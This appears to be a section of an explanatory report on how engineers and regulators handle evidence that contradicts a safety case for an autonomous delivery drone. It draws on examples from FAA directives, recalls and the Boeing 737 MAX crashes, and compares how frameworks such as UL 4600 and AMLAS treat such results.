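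If a proof gives a drone's maximum stopping distance as 2 metres, but a fully loaded drone takes 2.5 metres on a test site, the mathematics may still be correct. Engineers should therefore compare the measured speed, delay and deceleration with the values in the proof. If the drone slowed at only 1.33 metres per second squared instead of 2, the assumed deceleration was wrong. Limiting the descent speed to 1.7 metres per second would bring the stopping distance back below 2 metres. If all the measurements match the assumptions, the installed software may differ from the version that the engineers verified. In both cases, they have to withdraw the claim until they have found and fixed the cause. If every physical test passes but a proof tool finds a counterexample, that also counts against the claim, provided the input can occur in service.

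An accident after a good record can cast doubt on the claimed accident rate, on a sub-claim, or on both. If the drone hits someone within its first million deliveries, the claimed rate of one in 10 million could still be right, because at that rate there was about a 10 percent chance of at least one such accident. If it happens within the first 50,000, the chance was only 0.5 percent. The cause may refute a sub-claim even if the claimed rate is still plausible. If the investigation finds that the laser never detects people lying down, the company has to fix this, however many safe deliveries it has made.

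The law on defects works in much the same way. The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, and a carmaker has to recall a car with a safety defect even if the model has few crashes. Waymo's school bus recall is an example. Regulators still have to decide how urgently to act. After conventional software caused a Boeing 737 MAX to crash in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA issued new instructions for pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

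| Framework | What engineers should do with a result that contradicts the case |
|---|---|
| AMLAS | Return to the stage that the result calls into question, and repeat the stages after it |
| EASA | Use the recorded data to find the cause, and introduce any new model through the change process |
| FAA | Show that the deployed system meets its requirements, whatever process produced it |
| UL 4600 | Treat the result as evidence that a claim is false, then correct the system or the claim |
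| FDA change plan | Record the failure, and do not release a retrained model that failed its agreed tests |

None of these frameworks has a formula for weighing a proof against a test or an accident against a crash rate. The developer usually makes the first judgement and has an incentive to explain away bad results. UL 4600 reduces this temptation with safety performance indicators, which give each claim a measurement and a threshold. For example, the drone's developer could commit in advance to reopening the safety case if the laser stops more than 20 descents a year onto pads the network called clear. If the claimed rates are correct, this would happen in fewer than one year in 500.
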